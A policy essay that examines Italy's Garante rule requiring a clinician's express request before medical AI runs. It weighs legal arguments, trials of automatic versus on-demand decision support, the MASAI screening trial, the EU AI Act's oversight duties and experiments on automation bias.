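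The regulator may also have had a more practical motive. In a February 2023 text on its work on AI, Garante Privacy (2023) describes aiming to prevent the indiscriminate spread of systems that analyse citizens' health data, adopted by local and national bodies without central coordination. It mentions the distribution of public money as one reason. A request rule makes it harder for a health authority to quickly turn its database into a register of predicted illness, though it does not coordinate the bodies adopting these systems.

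The third premise, that running AI automatically amounts to profiling a population or easily becomes it, is the weak one. Software that reads each chest X-ray on arrival handles only people who came for a chest X-ray. It looks for disease that is already visible and need not compare patients or predict future illness. Van Quathem warned that the Garante's narrow view of preventive medicine and healthcare could have important consequences for many AI and e-health tools if the rest of the EU confirmed it. A family doctor who uses a computer to calculate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack is profiling her under the GDPR's definition, yet few people would call this a purpose separate from care.

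The heart-attack example helps the Garante's case. The calculation counts as ordinary care because a doctor makes it for a patient she is treating, for a reason connected with that patient. If someone ran the same formula on every adult in Friuli, the Garante would call it population profiling. After the January 2023 fines, the Garante needed a way to distinguish the two, and a clinician's request is a simple one. It published the guidance less than nine months later. That need seems the most likely origin of the request rule, though the Garante has not confirmed it.

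The regulator has treated other tools similarly. Cecamore lists the shared hospital file and online delivery of test results among the cases that need the patient's consent, although both plainly serve care. Requiring a clinician's request is less demanding than requiring the patient's consent.

If this is where the rule came from, however, the Garante wrote it too broadly. The problem in Friuli came from scoring people who had not sought care. A rule against doing that unless a specific law allowed it would have addressed the problem without restricting the X-ray software.

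### The clinician should direct the inquiry

The argument from professional judgement has nothing to do with privacy.

1. A clinician answers for her diagnosis, so she should control the inquiry that leads to it.
2. Deciding which tests to use, and for which question, is part of that control.
3. Software that runs unasked makes this decision for her.
4. AI should therefore wait until she asks.

Several passages of the guidance suggest reasons for requiring a clinician's request. In point 10, the Garante refers to professionals' ethical duties when using information about a patient's health and choosing an appropriate and proportionate treatment. In point 6, it cites a 2021 warning by the Consiglio superiore di sanità, the health ministry's scientific advisory council, that misuse of AI can give professionals and patients illusory expectations.

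There is also a statistical reason to let clinicians choose. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of the cancers in a set of scans and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy scans. If it reads 1,000 scans and 10 of the patients have cancer, it will find 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about one flag in twelve is right. Now suppose doctors request it only when something worries them, and 200 of 1,000 such patients have cancer. The program will find 180 of them and raise 80 false alarms, so more than two flags in three are right. The software is the same in both cases, but its flags are more reliable in the second because the doctors selected patients who were more likely to have cancer. The drawback is that nobody learns what the program would have found in the other patients.

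All this concerns the decision to run a tool, whereas the Council of State's principle of non-exclusivity demands that its answer be judged, which is a separate act. A request might even make that judgment worse, if people put more trust in advice they have asked for.

The best answer on the Garante's behalf is that requesting a reading gives a doctor some preparation for judging it. A doctor who requests one because she suspects a collapsed lung has a question in mind and can notice when the answer does not fit it, whereas a doctor who finds an unexplained flag on her screen must first work out what it refers to. Experiments are needed to show whether this preparation changes how carefully clinicians check, and no rule about the start of processing can guarantee that it will.

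### What the SCHUFA judgment adds

The EU Court of Justice decided a case on 7 December 2023 that turns the same objection into a legal problem. The Garante had published the guidance two months earlier, but the question was already public by then, because an Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises it before judgment, had delivered an opinion in the case on 16 March (listed in Orlando, 2023).

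The case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), was about credit scoring, not medicine. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

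The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. It found that all three of the article's conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score by purely automated means. And the effect on the applicant was serious, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

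The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation of an automated decision, and the bank could not provide one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A clinician's request would almost certainly not have changed this result. Lenders ordinarily already request a SCHUFA score when a customer applies for credit, and the Court was concerned with how the lender used the score afterwards.

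An emergency doctor might request an AI risk score for a man with chest pain and get a low one. The hospital's protocol is to send low-scoring patients home, and its doctors depart from the score perhaps once in 500 cases. The doctor has met the Garante's rule by expressly requesting the score for a named patient. But a court that applied the reasoning in *SCHUFA* could well find that the score was the decision, and being sent home with a heart attack affects a person at least as much as being refused a loan. The hospital would then need the man's explicit consent or a specific law, because the exception for care does not apply under Article 22(4). A second hospital might run the same program automatically on everyone with chest pain, while its doctors examine each patient and often overrule the score. That hospital would break the Garante's rule but probably fall outside Article 22.

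The judgment needs some adjustment before it can apply to medicine. The Court was dealing with contracts and two separate companies, whereas a hospital usually controls both the scoring and the use of the score. This narrows the gap between the two steps, but also makes it harder for the hospital to claim that somebody else decided. Frequent agreement with a program is also poor proof of strong reliance on it. If a program is right 98 times in 100, a careful doctor will agree with it about that often. A court would learn more from the cases in which the program was wrong, and from whether doctors had the time and information to disagree.

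A request could still serve as evidence, though the click that started the software would prove little by itself. If the record shows that a doctor noted her own suspicion, asked a specific question and sometimes rejected the answers, the hospital can argue that the score was one consideration among several.

### A request leaves a name on the record

The argument from attribution treats the request as a record.

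1. When AI has contributed to a wrong diagnosis, the patient should be able to find out who decided to use it.
2. If AI runs automatically, no clinician made that decision for this patient.
3. A recorded request identifies a person, a time and a patient.
4. AI should therefore run only on a recorded request.

The order of the guidance supports this reading, because the call for rules on professional liability comes directly after the request rule. In its report for 2022, the Garante describes a procedure for shared patient files that closely resembles an express request but also requires a stated reason. Professionals who are not treating the patient may open a file in specific circumstances, such as when a colleague asks for a second opinion, and must declare the reason when they open it.

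The record may put the blame on the person with the least control. The hospital and the manufacturer, not the radiologist who clicks "analyse", chose the program, tested it on local patients and set the threshold at which it raises a flag. If the record contains only her name, she is the easiest person to sue. Missing entries may hurt her too, because a record of every request also shows each patient for whom she made none. A cautious radiologist might therefore request a reading for everyone, which would have the same result as running the AI automatically but take more clicks.

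A regulator can identify who is responsible for using AI even if no clinician requested it. In the Friuli cases, no clinician had asked for the scores, yet the Garante had little trouble holding the health authorities accountable. Running the software automatically can make responsibility clearer, because the decision to do so is plainly the hospital's.

A log of AI use can record the clinician's name, the software version, the threshold, who set it and the result shown on the screen. Such a log would protect a radiologist who asked the program to look for nodules and received a false all-clear. Defenders of the rule can cite this protection, but a hospital can keep equally detailed logs for software that runs automatically. A request adds only the fact that the clinician wanted that reading, which matters legally only if the law attaches consequences to her choice.

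## Evidence on AI that runs automatically and AI that is asked for

The arguments for the express-request rule rest on law and professional duty, and do not establish whether patients do better or worse when AI waits for a clinician's request. Researchers were studying a similar question long before the Garante published its guidance. Most of their trials tested older decision support, such as reminders that a patient is due for a blood test, rather than AI. But some of these programs gave doctors advice automatically while others waited for the doctor to open them, so the trials give some idea of what is lost by requiring a request.

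### Reviews of older decision support

An early review, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005), covered 70 randomised trials from searches up to 2003. Decision support significantly improved clinical practice in 68 per cent of them. The strongest predictor of success was that the advice reached clinicians automatically as part of their normal work (P < 0.00001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation). Systems were also more likely to succeed if they recommended an action, gave advice when and where the clinician was deciding, and ran on a computer rather than on paper. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

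This finding only suggests an answer, because it comes from comparing different trials. Trials of automatic systems may have differed from trials of on-demand ones in the doctors who took part, the diseases involved and the quality of the advice. Developers who took care to fit their software into a doctor's routine may also have been more careful with the rest of it.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) repeated the analysis with more trials and got a different result. It used meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point and estimates how the results vary with the features of the systems. Across its 162 trials, automatic advice did not predict success. Systems that displayed their advice inside the electronic patient record or the ordering screen did worse than others (odds ratio 0.37), possibly because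 clinicians saw each message among many others. Of the other reviews, two support automatic advice and one more opposes it, according to *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018).

The benefit of decision support in trials was also modest. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from about 39 per cent to about 45 per cent in a typical trial. Thirty trials also reported clinical endpoints, such as controlled blood pressure, with a median gain of 0.3 percentage points. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more in recommended care, but Kwan and colleagues could not work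 out how these trials differed from the rest.

These reviews are only historical background for anyone deciding how to set up X-ray software. Roshanov and colleagues excluded systems used for image analysis, and Kwan and colleagues excluded specialised diagnostic systems such as those in medical imaging. The Garante's rule matters most for this kind of software.

### Trials that set alerts against requests

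In *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*, van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008) directly compared automatic alerts with advice that doctors had to request from the same software. The software applied the Dutch guidelines on dyslipidaemia, an unhealthy level of fats in the blood. The study randomly assigned 38 general practices in the Netherlands, with 77 doctors and 87,886 patients, to receive alerts, request the advice, or work without the software.

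After a year, doctors with alerts had screened 65 per cent of the patients who were due for screening, compared with 35 per cent for doctors who had to ask for advice and 25 per cent for those without the software. Of the patients who needed treatment, the three groups treated 66, 40 and 36 per cent respectively. The trial's relative risks for screening were lower than these percentages imply, at 1.76 with alerts and 1.28 with on-demand advice compared with no software, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between practices. The confidence interval for on-demand advice ran from 0.98 to 1.68, so the trial did not clearly show that it increased screening.

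These results measure whether doctors followed a guideline, not whether fewer patients had heart attacks. The doctors were also used to computers. De Jonghe notes in an appraisal of the trial, *Une aide électronique automatique plutôt qu'à la demande améliore-t-elle la décision de*, that they had to have already replaced their paper files with electronic ones.

A Canadian trial supported alerts less clearly. Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues, in *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, gave 28 family doctors in Montreal a prescribing system that checked for problems such as excessive doses, allergies and interactions. For half the doctors, the system ran its check and showed alerts automatically. The other half saw the same alerts only if they clicked "drug review". All the doctors could choose how serious a problem had to be before the system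 displayed it. The table shows what happened to the problems over about six months. The fourth row was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Prescribing problems | Doctors who had to ask | Doctors with automatic alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Hidden by the doctor's severity setting | 2,524 | 4,402 |
| Unseen because the doctor did not use the system | 1,320 | 1,435 |
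| Left for the doctor to see | 601 | 668 |
| Seen | 41 | 668 |
| Led to a changed prescription | 31 | 81 |

The doctors who had to ask saw fewer than 1 per cent of all the problems. That figure exaggerates the effect of having to ask, because most of the problems would have stayed hidden in either group. If the subtraction is right, these doctors could have seen 601 problems by clicking and saw 41, or about 7 per cent. They changed the prescription for three in four of the problems they saw, while the doctors with automatic alerts changed it for one in eight. The automatic alerts still led to more changes, about 12 per 100 problems that doctors could have seen, compared with 5 per 100 in the group that had to ask.

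Yet patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have a prescribing problem at the end of the trial (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.32). Patients whose doctors received automatic alerts were less likely to be taking two drugs of the same type, but somewhat more likely to be taking a drug unsuited to one of their illnesses. The trial was small, and random assignment left the two groups of doctors uneven. In the year before the trial, the doctors who later had to ask for alerts wrote about 16 electronic prescriptions per 100 visits, compared with 29 in the other group, so they may have asked rarely partly because they disliked the system.

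The type of advice may explain why alerts did better in the Dutch trial. A cholesterol reminder suggests something the doctor has not yet done but would probably agree to do, while a drug alert warns against a decision she has just made, often for a patient who has tolerated the drug for years. Software that points out a nodule on an X-ray seems closer to the reminder, since a radiologist who overlooked the nodule did not decide to ignore it. This is a reason to expect running AI automatically to help in radiology, though neither trial tested this.

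Van de Velde and colleagues found three studies that directly compared automatic with on-demand advice. Recommended care was more common with automatic advice, by a median of 22 percentage points. This was the largest effect of any feature they examined, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and the three studies reported no results on patients' health. The three studies may include the Dutch trial, so this finding and the trial's result should not count as independent support.

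### How often clinicians ask

The Canadian figures suggest that a request rule can reduce use of the software to almost nothing. Broader data on use are limited. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that only 55 of the 443 trials that met their other criteria reported how often clinicians used decision support software. In those 55, clinicians used it on about 34 per cent of the occasions when they could have. In the studies that counted clinicians instead of occasions, about a third of clinicians never used it.

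Kouri and colleagues' figure of 34 per cent covers both tools that clinicians had to open and automatic ones they were free to ignore, and the results varied enormously between studies. Kouri and colleagues also checked whether automatic delivery was linked to more use, but it was not one of the two features that predicted use in the end. Those features were a formal check of the patient data feeding the system and action on other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a medicine.

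The software's design probably matters as much as the rule. The Canadian doctors, who saw about 30 patients a day, had to remember that the drug review existed and find it in a menu. A radiologist with an "analyse" button beside every image has a much easier task and might press it almost every time. The Garante's rule permits both designs. The Canadian trial, though good evidence about the menu, is rather weak evidence about how clinicians would use a button.

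### Breast screening in Sweden

The best recent evidence on AI that runs without a request for each patient comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the hospital's image archive made the random assignment after each examination and sent half of the women's images to the AI software, so no clinician chose which images it would analyse.

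The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the scores from the start, but they had to turn on the marks and were instructed to do so at the end of their own reading. For the 1 per cent of examinations rated riskiest, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

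Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard screening group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They called back nearly the same number of women without cancer in each group, 772 with AI and 765 with standard screening. The AI group needed 61,248 readings by radiologists, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 needed for standard screening.

A harder test of screening is the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided before the trial to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent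 higher than the standard one. The result narrowly met that test, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement of the results, presents the difference as a 12 per cent reduction. That goes further than the evidence. The difference amounts to 82 interval cancers against 93, and chance could easily have produced it. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues offer those counts only as description.

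The share of cancers caught by screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent with AI, a statistically significant increase. This share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have come to light more than two years after screening, or never. Finding cancers that would never have come to light raises the percentage but exposes women to treatment they do not need.

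The types of cancer found are reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds will provide more evidence. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so a programme with less experienced staff could get different results.

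MASAI is strong evidence that this AI, running automatically, can replace most second readings without reducing safety. It is only indirect evidence against a request rule, because the trial had no group of radiologists who had to ask for the AI. The drawbacks of requiring a request depend on which of the software's two jobs the rule covers.

Sorting the examinations saved most of the work, but it is suitable only under a standing request. A radiologist who opens an image to decide whether to ask for a score has already spent much of the time the score was meant to save.

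The marks are different because radiologists in the trial turned them on after their own reading, so in principle they could have requested the analysis at that moment instead. If they did so for every woman, much of the gain in detection might remain, though some of it may have come from seeing the scores beforehand. If they asked only about images that worried them, they would probably lose much of the gain. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, ecancer reports. Nobody followed up those mammograms at the time, so they are among the least likely to prompt a request.

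### False alarms and missed cases

A false mark adds little work in breast screening, where a radiologist looks at every image anyway, but a false alert on a ward interrupts other work. After enough false alerts, clinicians start to dismiss alerts without considering them, including the correct ones. This *alert fatigue* is the best practical argument for running AI only when a clinician asks for it.

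Alerts are more reliable when doctors choose whom to test, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scans. The following example also includes the sick patients they leave out. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and 2 per cent of them, or 200, have a certain disease. The program detects 80 per cent of the patients who have it (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who do not (its *specificity*). If it runs on everyone, it raises 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, because it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 9,800 patients without the disease. A doctor who answers every alert will find the disease in about one of every seven patients flagged.

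Now suppose the program runs only on request, and clinicians request it for the 2,000 patients they consider most at risk. They judge fairly well, so this group contains 120 of the 200 patients with the disease.

| | Runs on all 10,000 patients | Requested for 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who are tested | 200 | 120 |
| True alerts | 160 | 96 |
| False alerts | 980 | 188 |
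| Alerts for each true case | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Tested but missed | 40 | 24 |
| Never tested | 0 | 80 |
| Total without an alert | 40 | 104 |

Requiring clinicians to request the AI avoids 792 false alerts but leaves 64 more sick patients without a true alert. That is about 12 false alerts avoided for each additional missed case, which is a bad trade-off for a curable cancer and perhaps a good one for a mild condition that will soon become obvious. Doctors are also less likely to find the disease some other way in the 80 untested patients, because nobody suspected they had it.

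The figures in the second column depend on the clinicians' judgement. If they chose the 2,000 patients at random, only 40 would have the disease, the program would find 32 of them, and an alert would be no more reliable than if the program ran on every patient. The example also slightly overstates the benefit of requests, because it assumes that the program is equally accurate in both groups. Patients who worry a doctor but turn out not to have the disease often resemble patients who have it, so the program would probably raise more false alerts among them.

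Alert fatigue can reverse the comparison, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. The example has 160 true alerts when the AI runs automatically (first column) and 96 when clinicians request it (second column), so requests lead to more treated patients if doctors act on automatic alerts less than 60 per cent as often as on requested ones. In the Canadian trial, doctors changed the prescription after 12 per cent of automatic alerts and 76 per cent of requested ones. At those rates, doctors would act on about 19 of the 160 true automatic alerts and 73 of the 96 requested ones. But the example assumes that clinicians make requests for 2,000 patients, and the Canadian doctors hardly made any.

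Doctors in Montreal ignored the most serious alerts about as often as less serious ones. Tamblyn and colleagues report that doctors with automatic alerts changed the prescription after 7 of 57 alerts about drugs the patient should never take, and after 62 of 492 about drugs to avoid if possible, or about one in eight in each case. Some of the overrides were sensible, though. Doctors said they overrode 97 of 585 alerts because the information in the system was incorrect, and the most common false alert of the most serious kind arose because pharmacists had recorded the length of a treatment wrongly. A high override rate can therefore result from bad alerts as much as from doctors' fatigue.

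A hospital can also reduce alerts by running the software on everyone and raising the threshold at which it alerts staff. Suppose a stricter setting detects 60 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other patients. Among the same 10,000 patients, it would raise 120 true alerts and 294 false ones, or about three and a half alerts for each true case. This would find more sick patients than running the software only on request, with somewhat more false alerts. A real program could do this only if it separated sick patients from healthy ones well enough. The Swedish trial used a similar approach, in that about seven in ten examinations received no marks.

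Systems can also require doctors to give a reason before they dismiss an alert. In the trials that Roshanov and colleagues reviewed, systems with this requirement were much more likely to succeed, but Van de Velde and colleagues found little or no difference between systems with and without it. Making alerts hard to dismiss can also do harm. In one trial that Roshanov and colleagues describe, an alert designed to be hard to override warned doctors who were about to combine warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when a pharmacist telephoned instead. The researchers stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

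Few researchers have tested remedies for alert fatigue. Only 17 of the 122 trials in the review by Kwan and colleagues used software designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind, and their results were not clearly better than those of the other trials.

### Carrying the results over to sepsis and stroke

A hospital cannot assume that sepsis warnings will do as well as the Swedish screening software. A woman has one mammogram per screening round, whereas sepsis software may score the same inpatient every hour, and each score is another chance of a false alert. Suppose each hourly score for a patient without sepsis has a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alert. If the hours were independent, 21 per cent of these patients would have at least one false alert in a day. A patient's temperature usually changes little from one hour to the next, so the real figure would be lower. Still, software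 with a specificity of 99 per cent per score can produce many false alerts per patient. A hospital should ask its supplier how many alerts the software gives per true case, and how many of them came before staff already suspected sepsis.

Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of a favourable result were more than four times as high when a system's own developers ran the trial. This may be because developers know best how to make their system work, or because they are less willing to publish a failure. Either way, a hospital that buys the system needs results from places that did not help build it.

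For stroke software, the question is whether a request rule would delay treatment, since the main promised benefit is speed. A doctor can request the AI reading along with the scan, so the rule would delay only patients whose stroke nobody suspected. A study of the rule would have to count those patients separately, because an average over all scans could show no delay even if a few patients lost hours. It would also have to follow them long enough to see whether faster treatment left them less disabled.

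The Dutch and Canadian trials compared alerts with requests but did not test AI, while the Swedish trial tested AI but had no requests. To compare automatic AI with requested AI, researchers could randomly assign departments to two groups that use the same program at the same threshold. The program would run on every patient in one group and only when a clinician asked in the other.

Such a trial would have to be large. The Swedish researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers, and the difference between automatic and requested AI might be smaller. Researchers would also need to know what the program would have found in patients for whom no clinician requested it. They could follow those patients for years through disease registers or, more quickly, run the program on their data without showing anyone the result. In Italy, the Garante's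 request rule would not forbid running the program this way, because the purpose would be research.

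## Whether a request leads to real oversight

When a radiologist clicks "analyse", the hospital has a record that she wanted an AI reading, but not of whether she will check the result. The Council of State's principle of non-exclusivity requires that she be able to control, validate or refute that result, and the request rule does not ensure this. Researchers have tested how well people check AI results, including doctors who could choose whether to consult an AI.

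### What a clinician needs in order to oversee AI

A clinician can oversee an AI reading effectively only if five conditions hold. She needs to know the program's limits, for instance that its training data included few images of women with breast implants. She needs time to check the reading. To check it, she also needs information that does not come from the program, such as the image itself or the patient's history. She needs the authority to disagree without having to justify herself to a manager each time. Finally, someone has to record her disagreements so that the hospital can learn whether she or the program is right more often.

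The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly addresses this issue for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the provision as it stood in July 2026, sets out the duties of the *provider*, usually the manufacturer. The Commission's *Article 26* sets out those of the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital.

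| Condition | Articles 14 and 26 | What an express request adds |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | The provider must make it possible to understand them, and the hospital must appoint trained people | Nothing |
| Time | No express duty, though the "necessary support" a hospital owes its overseers could include it | Nothing |
| Independent information | No express duty | Possibly a look at the patient or the image before asking |
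| Authority to disagree | The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output | Control over whether the AI runs |
| A record of disagreement | The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The time and author of the request, but not what she did with the answer |

Article 14 comes closest to the Garante's rule where it requires that the overseer be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system. This lets a clinician decline to use AI, whereas the Garante requires her to request it before it is used. A hospital that runs AI on every scan could satisfy Article 14 by letting its radiologists ignore the results.

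The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems right for hospitals, because a manufacturer can warn of the bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in a shift.

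### When the AI Act's duties begin

Neither article applies to medical AI yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both. The duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body, a group that includes most diagnostic software. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients.

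The recitals of the amending regulation cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as causes. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Act will apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model that a hospital buys after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Italy's public hospitals probably count as public authorities, but a private clinic could keep using an unchanged program with no duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer.

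The manufacturer's duties may also be reduced. By August 2027 the European Commission must adopt acts specifying where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and in those areas it may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital could still have to appoint competent overseers for a device whose manufacturer no longer had to follow every part of Article 14.

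According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, negotiators rejected a proposal to move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where neither article would apply. But a reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could reopen the question. The reform is still going through Parliament, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee has approved its own version.

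Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required hospitals to address their staff's *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Hospitals must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### From asking to overseeing

Until 2028, an Italian hospital may cite its clinicians' requests as evidence that they oversee AI. A request is good evidence of oversight only if the clinician made it because of a question about this patient, formed some view of her own before reading the answer, would notice if the answer were wrong, and would respond sensibly if she and the program disagreed.

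The Garante's rule does not require clinicians to give a reason for requesting AI, so it does not even ensure that they have a question about the patient. A radiologist may have a specific question about the first scan of the morning but be clicking out of habit by the fortieth, and the record will look the same for both. A hospital could ask for a one-line explanation with each request, but busy staff would probably soon paste in the same line every time.

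### Noticing wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on radiologists who receive wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a rating they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared these ratings themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

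| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the image and were trained to read it, yet most still misread it when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the study simulated an AI that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and few hospitals would keep such a program for long. The suggestions also appeared without the radiologists requesting them, so a supporter of the Garante's rule could say that the experiment shows the danger of running AI automatically.

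That reply is much harder to make about a 2025 trial. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model, if they judged them useful. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

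Three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent in the group given flawed advice in half its cases, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. In the cases with flawed advice, reasoning scores probably fell by about twice the average difference, or some 28 points.

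NEJM Clinician, which summarised the trial for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. They did so by choice, yet the errors still went uncaught. This is the best evidence against treating a request as proof of oversight.

The trial cannot show whether doctors who choose to consult an AI check its advice more carefully than doctors who receive it unasked, because both groups were free to ask. It also cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. The training may have helped somewhat, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a doctor who has seen 200 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one.

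*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. It reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below the baseline without AI, while correct ones raised the probability of a right decision tenfold (presumably the review means the odds). The review adds that people defer more to a program as its output gets harder to verify. Time and independent information therefore matter most in difficult cases, where clinicians are also most likely to want help.

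Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that tested whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether the doctor who wrote a note had the assessment, and it did little better than chance (P = 0.81). Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups either, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens on the rare occasion when the advice is badly wrong.

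### Forming a view first

A clinician who has already reached her own conclusion can compare the AI's answer with it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the order matters by having 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. Others had to enter a provisional reading before seeing them, and could then revise it.

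The radiologists who entered a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they found the AI less useful. Entering a provisional reading did not make them slower overall, though delay is probably the drawback that would worry hospitals most.

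A larger study in *Nature Medicine* had family doctors and lay people judge photographs of skin lesions with different kinds of help, from a bare AI prediction to a written explanation by a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from one researcher's university department, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. Doctors deferred especially strongly when the language model's explanation came first.

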